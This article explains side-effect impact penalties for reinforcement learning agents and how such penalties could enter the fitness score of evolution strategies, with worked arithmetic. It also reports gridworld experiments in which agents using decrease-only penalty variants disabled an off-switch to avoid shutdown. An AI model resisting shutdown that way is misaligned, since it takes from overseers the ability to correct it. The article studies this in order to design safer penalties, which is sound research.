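# Impact penalties without per-step credit assignment: relative reachability and attainable utility in evolutionary and other black-box search

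## How an impact penalty scores one action

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward so that the agent changes its surroundings no more than its task requires. In the usual example, a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The designer rewarded only fast arrival, so the robot scores highest by walking straight through the vase. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the environment that the task did not require and the designer would not want. The designer could penalize broken vases, but the room also contains a lamp, and someone may later leave a laptop on the floor. An impact penalty measures how much the agent has changed the world relative to some point of comparison, so the designer doesn't have to list every object to protect.

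Two penalties of this kind recur throughout the literature. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states of the world. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how much the agent has changed its own ability to earn other rewards. At every step, both assign a number to the action the agent has just taken, usually by comparing it with doing nothing.

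Evolutionary training has no obvious place for a per-action penalty. An evolution strategy makes many slightly different copies of a controller, runs each copy through a whole episode, and moves towards the copies with the best total scores. The search uses only these totals, not the individual steps behind them. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used this method to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. Can a single impact score, computed for a whole episode, replace a penalty that scores actions one at a time?

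How often the search receives a learning signal is separate from what the penalty compares. A designer could compute 200 step-by-step comparisons, add them up, and give the evolutionary search only the sum. The signal would be sparse, but the comparisons would still be fine-grained. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) draws a related distinction between safe exploration, a learning problem about avoiding harmful actions during training, and side effects, a reward-design problem about removing the incentive for harmful actions. If side effects are mostly a matter of reward design, the choice of optimiser might matter less than it seems, depending on how the penalties work in detail.

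### Terms

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do next, such as step to the left. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run from a starting state, which might end when the robot reaches the far wall or after 200 steps.

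Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onward, which in both penalties is calculated for the best possible behaviour. A Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving as well as possible afterwards.

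A noop is the action of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it strictly, as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The inaction policy always chooses the noop.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in an episode caused its outcome. If the robot breaks the vase at step 12 of 200 and the designer reports only a poor total at the end, the total doesn't identify step 12 as the cause, but a penalty computed at that step does. Turner and colleagues use the same contrast to argue for their method, saying that negative feedback after a mistake leaves the agent with a credit assignment problem, whereas their penalty applies to any action that disturbs an objective whose Q-function the agent already has.

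### Reward minus penalty

Krakovna and colleagues write the reward that the agent receives at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the action led to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state that the designer compares it with. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between the two states as a number. The factor $\beta$ sets how heavily impact counts against task reward.

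That exchange rate matters more than it might appear to, because $d$ doesn't separate acceptable irreversible effects from unacceptable ones. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase, and nothing in $d$ marks eggs as acceptable. The two cases differ in reward. Walking around the vase takes the robot only a little extra time, so even a modest penalty is enough to make it do so, whereas a cook that refuses to break eggs loses the whole omelette. This is also why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a hard constraint. A rule that forbids the agent ever to put the starting state out of reach would rule out omelettes however large the reward.

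Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that most proposals in the field fit this pattern. The designer can choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the scale separately. The paper also states the assumption that makes the approach plausible, which is that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be bad than good. The penalty roughly stands in for everything the designer would have said about the environment given unlimited patience.

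*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar formula. It defines the utility of an action as its outcome minus $\beta$ times a harm rate, and measures the harm against a reference action that the designer either fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy. In much of machine learning, a baseline is a level of performance to beat, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses the word for a reference point that measures impact and constrains behaviour. A robot is therefore not penalised just for scoring worse than its baseline on the task.

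### Three baselines

The simplest choice is the starting-state baseline, $s'_t = s_0$, which compares the current state with the state at the start of the episode. It works well when the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, it also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The agent can then lower its penalty by interference, which means preventing changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it.

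The whole-episode inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. An early version by Armstrong and Levinstein used a world in which the agent was never deployed. Lindner and colleagues observe that this comparison is slightly different, because even an idle robot's presence can influence its surroundings. The problem with whole-episode inaction is offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own earlier effect to lower the measured impact. For example, a robot that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can reduce its later penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

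Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop this. Its baseline state, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state reached by following the agent's actual history up to the previous step and then taking one noop. The penalty therefore measures what the last action changed, so the agent is penalized for each effect once, at the step that caused it, and a noop always has zero penalty.

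Suppose the robot breaks a vase at step 4, a customer eats a dish of sushi at step 7, and the robot takes a step along an empty corridor at step 10. At step 10, the starting-state comparison counts both the broken vase and the missing dish, while the whole-episode inaction comparison counts only the vase. The stepwise comparison counts neither, because both events happened before the imagined noop at step 10; the robot was already penalized for the vase at step 4. Each choice also depends on a guess about how the world comes to be arranged well. Turner and colleagues describe these guesses, in the same order, roughly as follows: the initial state is already arranged well, processes already under way will arrange it well, or processes keep rearranging it in response to what the agent does, as people do.

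Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. This holds for a cleaning robot, but an agent steering a car on a motorway will crash if it takes a noop. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, because the baseline already includes a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A better default, such as following the road, is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues regard the design of safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

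### Relative reachability

Relative reachability starts from a question about two states: how easily can the agent get from $x$ to $y$? Krakovna and colleagues define the answer as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor specific to reachability. If the quickest route takes three steps and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, reachability is $0.99^3$, or about 0.97. If no route exists, it is 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$ distance drops out and reachability is simply the probability of ever arriving, which in a world without chance is either 1 or 0.

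The obvious penalty to build from this is unreachability, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible change makes the exact baseline state permanently unreachable and raises the penalty to its maximum of 1. A robot that has broken one of a hundred vases therefore gets no further penalty for breaking the other ninety-nine.

Relative reachability replaces the question about one state with a question about all of them:

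$$\text{loss}(s) = \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\big), \qquad d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s} \text{loss}(s),$$

where $n$ is the number of states. For every state $s$, take the reachability of $s$ from the baseline and subtract its reachability from where the agent actually is. Keep the result if it is positive, since that is a loss, and replace it with zero otherwise. Then average over all states.

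Krakovna and colleagues work through a world with two vases and four states, in which the agent's only possible actions of consequence are to break one vase or the other. Call the states $s_1$ (both whole), $s_2$ (vase 1 broken), $s_3$ (vase 2 broken) and $s_4$ (both broken). With $\gamma_r = 1$ the reachabilities are these:

| From | to $s_1$ | to $s_2$ | to $s_3$ | to $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
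| $s_1$, both whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $s_2$, vase 1 broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $s_3$, vase 2 broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $s_4$, both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the baseline is $s_1$ and the agent breaks vase 1. Subtracting the second row from the first gives losses of 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the penalty is $2/4 = 1/2$. If the agent breaks both vases, the losses are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the penalty is $3/4$. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases. Discounting changes little. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the penalty for breaking one vase is $(1 + 0.99)/4$, just under $1/2$.

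The same arithmetic extends to any number of vases, provided that each is either whole or broken and nothing else varies. Breaking $k$ of them leaves a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all states within reach, so the penalty is $1 - 2^{-k}$. This is 0.5 for one vase, 0.999 for ten, and less than a thousandth higher for a hundred. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore only about twice the penalty for breaking one, and most of the difference comes from the first few. This happens because relative reachability weights all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about reaching them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which could make the later vases count for more.

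Suppose a detour around a vase reduces the robot's task reward by 2 points, and breaking the vase incurs a single penalty of one half, multiplied by $\beta$. The robot does better by taking the detour if $\beta$ is above 4. Suppose also that making an omelette earns a cook 50 points, and that breaking the eggs incurs the same penalty. The cook still does better by breaking them if $\beta$ is below 100. Any $\beta$ between 4 and 100 therefore works for both agents. This range is wide because of the numbers chosen here, and it would be narrow if the task reward barely exceeded the value of the shortcut.

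Relative reachability also penalises replacing one loss with another. If vase 2 would have broken anyway but the agent has somehow broken vase 1 instead, the baseline is $s_3$ and the current state is $s_2$. Two states are reachable from each, so a measure that only counts the agent's options doesn't change. The relative reachability penalty is $1/4$, because $s_3$ can't be reached from $s_2$. Krakovna and colleagues use a similar case to argue against penalising a drop in empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future states.

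The experimenters tested the deviation measures in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the Box environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back from there. The agent then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state on either route. Agents with the unreachability penalty took the short route under every baseline and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1. The experimenters chose $\beta$ separately for each penalty and environment, from eight values between 0.1 and 300, using a performance measure that the agent never received. The results therefore show each penalty at its best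 setting, which a designer without such a measure might miss. The exact formula also requires computing reachability between every pair of states, which limits it to worlds about this small.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues worry instead about the damage an agent can do before its designers notice and correct a mistake in its reward function. If a factory robot has already wrecked an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. They therefore argue that the agent should preserve its ability to do well under the correct reward function, which by assumption nobody has written down yet.

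Their answer is to preserve the ability to do well under other reward functions and hope that the correct one comes along for the ride. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$. For each, the agent learns a Q-function $Q_i$, the most reward it could obtain if that were its goal. These are auxiliary value functions: the agent never pursues them and uses them only to compute the penalty,

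$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|,$$

where $\varnothing$ is the noop. For each auxiliary goal, the formula compares the agent's prospects after taking the action with its prospects after doing nothing for one step, and adds up the differences without regard to sign.

In the two-vase example, suppose one auxiliary reward function gives 1 point for every step that begins with vase 1 whole, another does the same for vase 2, and $\gamma = 0.9$. While both vases are whole, doing nothing has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ under each function. If the agent breaks vase 1, it gets 1 point for that step under the first function and none afterward, so that value falls from 10 to 1. The value under the second function stays at 10, so the penalty is 9.

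Whether 9 is a lot depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and those are arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would make the penalty 90 and leave the best behaviour for each auxiliary goal exactly as it was. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a normaliser, the sum of the auxiliary values of doing nothing:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = Q_1(s,\varnothing) + \dots + Q_N(s,\varnothing).$$

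The agent then receives

$$R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \text{Penalty}(s,a) \,/\, \text{Scale}(s),$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the example, Scale is 20 and the ratio is 0.45. With the default $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.3, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. This version of Scale requires auxiliary rewards that are always positive. Dividing by it cancels a change of units but not a constant added to every reward. The designer can instead divide by the penalty of a mild reference action, which cancels both.

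The parameter $\lambda$ weights the penalty, as $\beta$ does, and Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. In their gridworlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, and all auxiliary values then drop to zero. The penalty for that last move equals Scale, so dividing by Scale gives 1 and the agent's net reward is $1 - \lambda$. This is negative when $\lambda > 1$, so the agent never finishes the task.

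Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, giving every state an arbitrary value between 0 and 1. Surprisingly, the agents still avoided pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a pacing human. The default was thirty auxiliary rewards, but five were enough. If the value functions of different goals were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number to find one that resembled "have no side effects", so Turner and colleagues take the result as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. Experiments on boards with a few dozen squares only weakly support such a general claim. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) provides better support, because a single random auxiliary reward was enough in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. More recently, *Calibrating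 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates both the penalty and the normaliser.

### One formula for both

The two penalties look less alike than they are. Krakovna and colleagues write both as a weighted sum of value differences,

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big),$$

in which $x$ runs over some sources of value, $V_x(s)$ is how well placed state $s$ is with respect to $x$, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ decides which differences count.

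| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ runs over | all states | auxiliary reward functions |
| $V_x(s)$ | how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ | the most reward the agent can obtain from $s$ under $x$ |
| $w_x$ | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of reward functions |
| $f(d)$ | $\max(d, 0)$, decreases only | $\lvert d \rvert$, any change |

Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility. If the agent has one auxiliary reward function per state, each giving 1 for arriving in that state and 0 otherwise, attainable utility becomes reachability, provided that the agent can receive each reward only once per episode. The formula of Turner and colleagues uses Q-values. When the auxiliary rewards depend only on the state and transitions are deterministic, $Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is $\gamma$ times the difference in value between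 the state after the action and the state after a noop, which is the stepwise inaction baseline.

Since the designer can pair either $f$ with either source of value, the choice of $f$ needs its own justification. Counting only decreases is more intuitive, because it is hard to see why an agent should be penalized for opening a locked door that brings more of the building within reach. An absolute $f$ does penalize this, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties can get in the way of desirable change. Lindner and colleagues add that impact can be neutral or positive, and that a measure of magnitude alone does not distinguish these cases from negative impact. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only negative effects.

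The argument for using the absolute difference is that it discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off to correct it, and the agent can hide. In the baseline, the agent does nothing and the designers deactivate it. It can then get no reward under any goal, so every auxiliary value is at its lowest. Hiding raises all of these values, which an absolute penalty penalizes heavily and a penalty on decreases ignores. The absolute penalty also gives the agent no reason to switch itself off unprompted.

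Experiments by both groups support this. In a gridworld with an off-switch, the variant of attainable utility preservation that counted only decreases disabled the switch, although it passed the other four tests that Turner and colleagues set. Krakovna and colleagues ran the same environment with the whole-episode inaction baseline and found that the decrease-only variants of both penalties disabled the switch, while the absolute variants did not. The choice of $f$ therefore determines which failure the designer risks. A designer who expects to correct the agent later has good reason to accept the drawbacks of $|d|$, but $\max(d,0)$ looks like the better choice for a narrow controller with no off-switch within its reach.

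### Effects that arrive late

Comparing states one step after an action can miss the action's delayed effects. Suppose the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase will fall off the end two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is whole in both the actual state and the stepwise inaction baseline. When it finally breaks, the latest baseline branches off from a state in which the vase is already on the belt, so it breaks there too. Directly comparing the two states therefore never shows a difference in whether the vase is broken.

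Value functions include future rewards, but they close the gap only in part, because they are calculated on the assumption of the best possible behaviour from the next step onwards. Turner and colleagues use the off-switch to show the problem. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is on. With their usual $\gamma$ of 0.996, disabling the switch at step 1 is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$. Doing nothing at step 1 is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 249$, because $Q(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of one noop followed by optimal behaviour, which here means disabling the switch at step 2. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give about 250. After normalisation with $\lambda = 0.67$, the agent loses less than 0.003, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching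 the goal.

The remedy is to extend the comparison with inaction rollouts, which are simulated continuations in which the agent does nothing from a given state on. The designer runs one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and compares the two futures. In the off-switch example, the agent that disabled the switch and then did nothing is still on at the end of its rollout, while the agent that did nothing throughout is off. The difference in attainable utility is large because the auxiliary policy can no longer disable the switch at step 2.

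How far to look is a further choice. Turner and colleagues let their planning agents simulate noops up to step 9 and compared the auxiliary values there. That is simple to compute, and it was enough: the planning version accepted shutdown, whereas the version without a model, which relied on the one-step formula, disabled the switch at ordinary settings of $\lambda$. Effects beyond the horizon escape. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the entire rollout, with discounting, and replace each value $V_x(s_t)$ by a rollout value

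$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big),$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction from $s_t$.

For the vase on the belt, let $V_x$ be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. In the rollout from the baseline, the vase survives and the rollout value is 1. In the rollout from the actual state, it breaks after $k$ steps and the rollout value is $1 - \gamma^k$. The robot receives the difference, $\gamma^k$, as a penalty at the step when it puts the vase on the belt. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 98 per cent of the penalty for smashing the vase immediately if the delay is two steps, and about 60 per cent if the delay is fifty steps.

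Computing the penalty this way requires a simulator, because a person or a learned model has to make a new prediction at every step of what the world would do if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the environment and left doing without one to later research. These predictions are easy to make in a gridworld, but for a robot in an office they may be harder than the task itself.

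### Side effects in evolutionary computation

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) applies the example of the robot and the vase to evolution. The robot's controller is evolved, and the fitness function, which gives each candidate controller a single score for the search to use, rewards arrival and omits the vase. As in reinforcement learning, this favours whichever controller arrives soonest, regardless of what happens to the vase. Lehman describes anticipating every possible harm by hand as "often unrealistic, and at best tedious".

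Lehman judged side effects to be an under-studied aspect of scaling up evolutionary computation. Researchers in evolutionary robotics mostly work with bare simulations that contain walls, the robot and perhaps a light switch or some tokens to collect, so side effects are often impossible by construction. They become a problem only when evolved controllers are used where people live and work. For those settings, Lehman proposed more training in which people choose which candidates breed, though people tire of this quickly. Lehman also named two ideas from machine learning that evolutionary computation might adapt: having agents settle for good enough instead of optimising without limit, and penalising changes to the environment.

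As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that uses relative reachability or attainable utility preservation in the fitness function of an evolution strategy or of neuroevolution (the evolution of neural networks). A workshop paper or student project may exist. For now, claims about how these penalties behave under evolutionary search rest on reasoning from their definitions and on results from related problems.

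Some related work comes close. *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization* (2022) develops an evolution strategy with convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning problems with constraints. Constraints suit cases in which the designer can say beforehand what the agent must not do, but the omelette example shows why they are a poor general measure of impact. Nilsen (2021), in *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, came closer in one respect. The thesis repeated the judgement that concrete safety problems remained under-studied in evolutionary computation, then evolved neural networks in two environments from AI Safety Gridworlds, the suite that includes the Box environment. It studied reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the reward signal or its own observations instead of doing the task. It compared four evolutionary algorithms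 and found that those that searched for varied behaviour were better at finding and keeping safe solutions. They did this by maintaining a diverse population, with no fitness term for impact on the environment.

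## How evolution strategies learn from one number per episode

An evolution strategy keeps one current version of the controller, which for a neural network is a long list of numbers called parameters. In each generation, the algorithm makes a batch of candidates by adding small random numbers to the current parameters, runs each candidate through an episode, and records its total score. It then averages the random changes, weighting each by its candidate's score, and moves the current parameters a small step in the direction of that average.

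Much later work builds on the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) published in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Their update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\,\big(F_1\epsilon_1 + F_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + F_n\epsilon_n\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the current list of parameters, $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random draws from a normal distribution, $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes, and $F_i$ is the score of the candidate $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$. There are $n$ candidates, and $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. Leaving out $\alpha$, the second term estimates a gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Strictly, it is the gradient of a blurred score, $\mathbb{E}[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)]$, which averages over the cloud of candidates around $\theta$. The formula contains no derivative of $F$,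 so the score can include anything a computer can work out once the episode is over, such as the number of broken vases.

Suppose a robot's controller has two parameters, one for speed and one for how much clearance it leaves around objects. Both currently stand at 0, and $\sigma = 0.1$. Four candidates run one episode each:

| Speed | Clearance | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 10.1 |
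| −0.1 | −0.1 | 9.9 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 10.5 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 9.5 |

The estimate is $(10.1 - 9.9 + 10.5 - 9.5)/(4 \times 0.1) = 3$ for speed and $(10.1 - 9.9 - 10.5 + 9.5)/(4 \times 0.1) = -2$ for clearance. With $\alpha = 0.01$, speed goes up by 0.03 and clearance goes down by 0.02, so the next robot drives a little faster and a little closer to the furniture. Real perturbations are less regular than these, so the estimate is noisier. The candidates in the table come in mirrored pairs, as in the experiments of Salimans and colleagues, because mirroring reduces the noise. Most implementations also rescale the scores within each generation. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, for example, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) subtract the generation's mean score and divide by its standard deviation.

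Genetic algorithms over network weights, the other common form of neuroevolution, select among candidates instead of averaging them. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such, Madhavan and colleagues kept the best-scoring candidates of each generation as parents, and made each new candidate by copying a random parent and adding noise. They also kept the single best candidate unaltered. Scores only determine which candidates are selected, and a bad candidate can be selected because of one lucky episode. To guard against this, they ran each of the top ten candidates through 30 more episodes before choosing the best. An impact penalty would need the same precaution, since a careless robot will sometimes miss the vase by chance.

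### Long episodes

Salimans and colleagues argued that evolution strategies have an advantage when episodes are long. They compared them with policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods that try out random actions and then make the actions from high-scoring episodes more likely. For an episode of $T$ steps with total score $R$, the two gradient estimates come from averaging

$$R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p(a_t;\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}.$$

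The policy gradient, on the left, has one random term for every action. If those terms are uncorrelated and no single action has much influence on $R$, the variance of the sum grows roughly in proportion to $T$. The evolution strategy, on the right, samples $\epsilon$ once, before the episode starts, so the size of $\epsilon/\sigma$ does not depend on $T$.

Policy-gradient methods usually reduce noise by discounting, which shortens the effective episode, and by learning a value function, which replaces part of the noisy total with a prediction. Both can bias the gradient estimate when actions have lasting effects. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 200 steps after its cause counts for only 13 per cent of its size. An evolution strategy needs neither method, which is an advantage when penalising lasting side effects such as a broken vase. However, it avoids value functions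 only in learning the task, since attainable utility preservation still needs auxiliary ones to compute its penalty.

The argument assumes a policy gradient that credits every action with the total for the whole episode. With a penalty at each step, a reinforcement learner can rule out actions taken after the vase broke. The argument also assumes that no single action matters much, which is false when one action does the damage. Finally, it covers only one source of variance. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, restate the argument for language models that act over many turns, and they note that evolution strategies can also get harder to run on longer tasks, since successes become rarer and scores less informative.

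They tested the prediction on Sudoku puzzles in which the model fills at most one cell per turn and receives a reward only for a complete solution. The comparison methods were PPO, which learns a value function, and GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same puzzle. The table shows the percentage of puzzles a 4-billion-parameter model solved.

| Fewest turns needed | Evolution strategy | GRPO, better of two settings | PPO |
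|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.6 | 85.4 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 62.5 | 67.7 | 56.3 |
| 15 | 53.1 | 40.6 | 0.0 |

The evolution strategy leads only on the longest puzzles, as the argument predicts. With 32 test puzzles per length, its lead there is four puzzles. Puzzles with more empty cells are also harder in other ways, so length may not fully explain the result.

### The price in data

An evolution strategy has to run whole episodes to get each number, and it uses nothing else from them. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues found that their evolution strategy needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C, a leading policy-gradient method of the time, to match its final scores on most Atari games. Processing the same amount of data took about a third of the computation, because there was no gradient to compute through the network and no value function to train. After training on 1 billion game frames, the evolution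 strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28 than A3C did after 320 million.

On simulated robots, the number of steps the evolution strategy needed to match the final performance of TRPO, another policy-gradient method, varied widely with the task. It needed about 7 times as many steps as TRPO on a hopping robot and 8 times as many on a walking one, but only 0.3 times as many on a swimming one.

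The method needed extra data, but it ran quickly across many processors. Machines that share their random seeds can reconstruct each other's perturbations, so they need to exchange only scores. A simulated humanoid took about 11 hours to learn to walk on a single 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. A designer with plenty of processors and a fast simulator may not mind the extra data, but it will be a problem if episodes run on a physical robot.

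### Evolution strategies in 2025 and 2026

The networks in these early experiments were small, and many researchers expected the method to fail on large ones because there would be too many directions to search. In *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, Lorenc and Neruda (2025) trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, to control a humanoid and play an Atari game. The transformers had up to 2.5 million parameters, and each run used 300 parallel workers. Lorenc and Neruda repeated their warning that gradient methods learn more from each episode.

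*Evolution Strategies at Scale* extended the method to models with billions of parameters, using only 30 candidates per generation. It tested them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 66.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and at most 55.1 per cent with reinforcement learning. The lead shrank when *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reran the evolution strategy and compared it with stronger reinforcement learning baselines. The same model then scored 58.9 per cent with the evolution strategy and 57.5 per cent with reinforcement learning.

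Why so few candidates suffice isn't settled, but pretraining seems to help. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that cutting the population from 64 to 16 reduced the training reward by 0.035 for a model with half a billion parameters and by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. Where large populations are still useful, they now take much less computation. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, build each perturbation from two thin matrices instead of a full matrix, which speeds up training about a hundredfold at large population sizes and let them use more than a million candidates per generation. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that in a simplified model this approximation increases the sampling variance by only about 0.1 per cent for a matrix 4,096 wide. They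 also drop each perturbation's mirrored partner, which halves the number of evaluations per perturbation.

Evolution strategies have had mixed results against current reinforcement learning. Using equal computation for both methods, Ba and colleagues found that GRPO usually improved a model's first answer more, while the evolution strategy did better when the model could try 16 or 32 times. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (Hoy, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches and buys over up to 15 turns. In a single run of each, the evolution strategy reached 72.7 per cent success and GRPO reached 77.3 per cent, though the evolution strategy used less than half the computation.

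It is also unclear whether evolution strategies disturb the rest of a model less than reinforcement learning does. When *Evolution Strategies at Scale* rewarded a model only for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced nonsense symbols unless it was penalised for moving away from the original model. The evolution strategy needed no such penalty. But the shopping agents that Hoy and colleagues trained with an evolution strategy lost 3.1 and 4.2 percentage points on two tests of general ability, while GRPO stayed within a point of the original model on both. Ba and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the parameters more than 40 times as far as GRPO, although performance on other tasks mostly held up. Hoy, Wang and Pan attribute much of this movement to a random walk in directions that barely affect the score. This is also a reason for care with side effects, because nothing in the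 update stops the robot's clearance from drifting if the score leaves out the vase.

### Subtracting the penalties from fitness

The remedy is to put the vase into the score. The designer computes the impact penalty at every step, exactly as for a reinforcement learner, adds up the results, and subtracts the sum from the task reward:

$$F(\theta) = \sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

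The second sum adds up the step penalties. Each $s'_{t+1}$ can still be the stepwise baseline state. The evolution strategy receives one number per candidate, as before.

In the example above, suppose the two candidates with less clearance break a vase. The penalty is one half at the step where the vase breaks and zero at every other step, and $\beta = 4$, so each loses 2 points. Their scores fall from 9.9 to 7.9 and from 10.5 to 8.5. The estimate for speed is still 3, but the estimate for clearance changes from −2 to $(10.1 - 7.9 - 8.5 + 9.5)/0.4 = 8$. The next robot stays farther from objects, even though the update contained no information about when the vase broke.

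Losing per-step credit assignment therefore doesn't by itself require a different baseline. A reinforcement learner that receives $r - \beta d$ at each step and an evolution strategy that receives the sum over the episode optimize the same objective but estimate its gradient differently. If the reinforcement learner discounts, the designer can multiply each term of the sum by the same $\gamma^t$. Abandoning the stepwise baseline needs another justification, such as how much computation the baseline takes or what the step penalties add up to over an episode.

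Evolution strategies are especially well suited to scores that compare separate runs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used one to make a model's answers consistent with its statements about what it knows. The score depended on two outputs from separate prompts, and ordinary gradient training on single examples could not optimise the relation between them. An impact score similarly compares what the robot did with a run in which it did nothing.

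The blurring may also help, because it should favour controllers with some margin for error. A controller that passes the vase with a centimetre to spare incurs no penalty itself, but many of its perturbed neighbours hit the vase, and the evolution strategy optimises the average over those neighbours. The size of the margin depends on $\sigma$, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for an impact penalty.

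### One harmful action among 200

The total doesn't show which action caused the harm. A broken vase appears in it only as a loss of 2 points, mixed in with everything else that makes scores differ.

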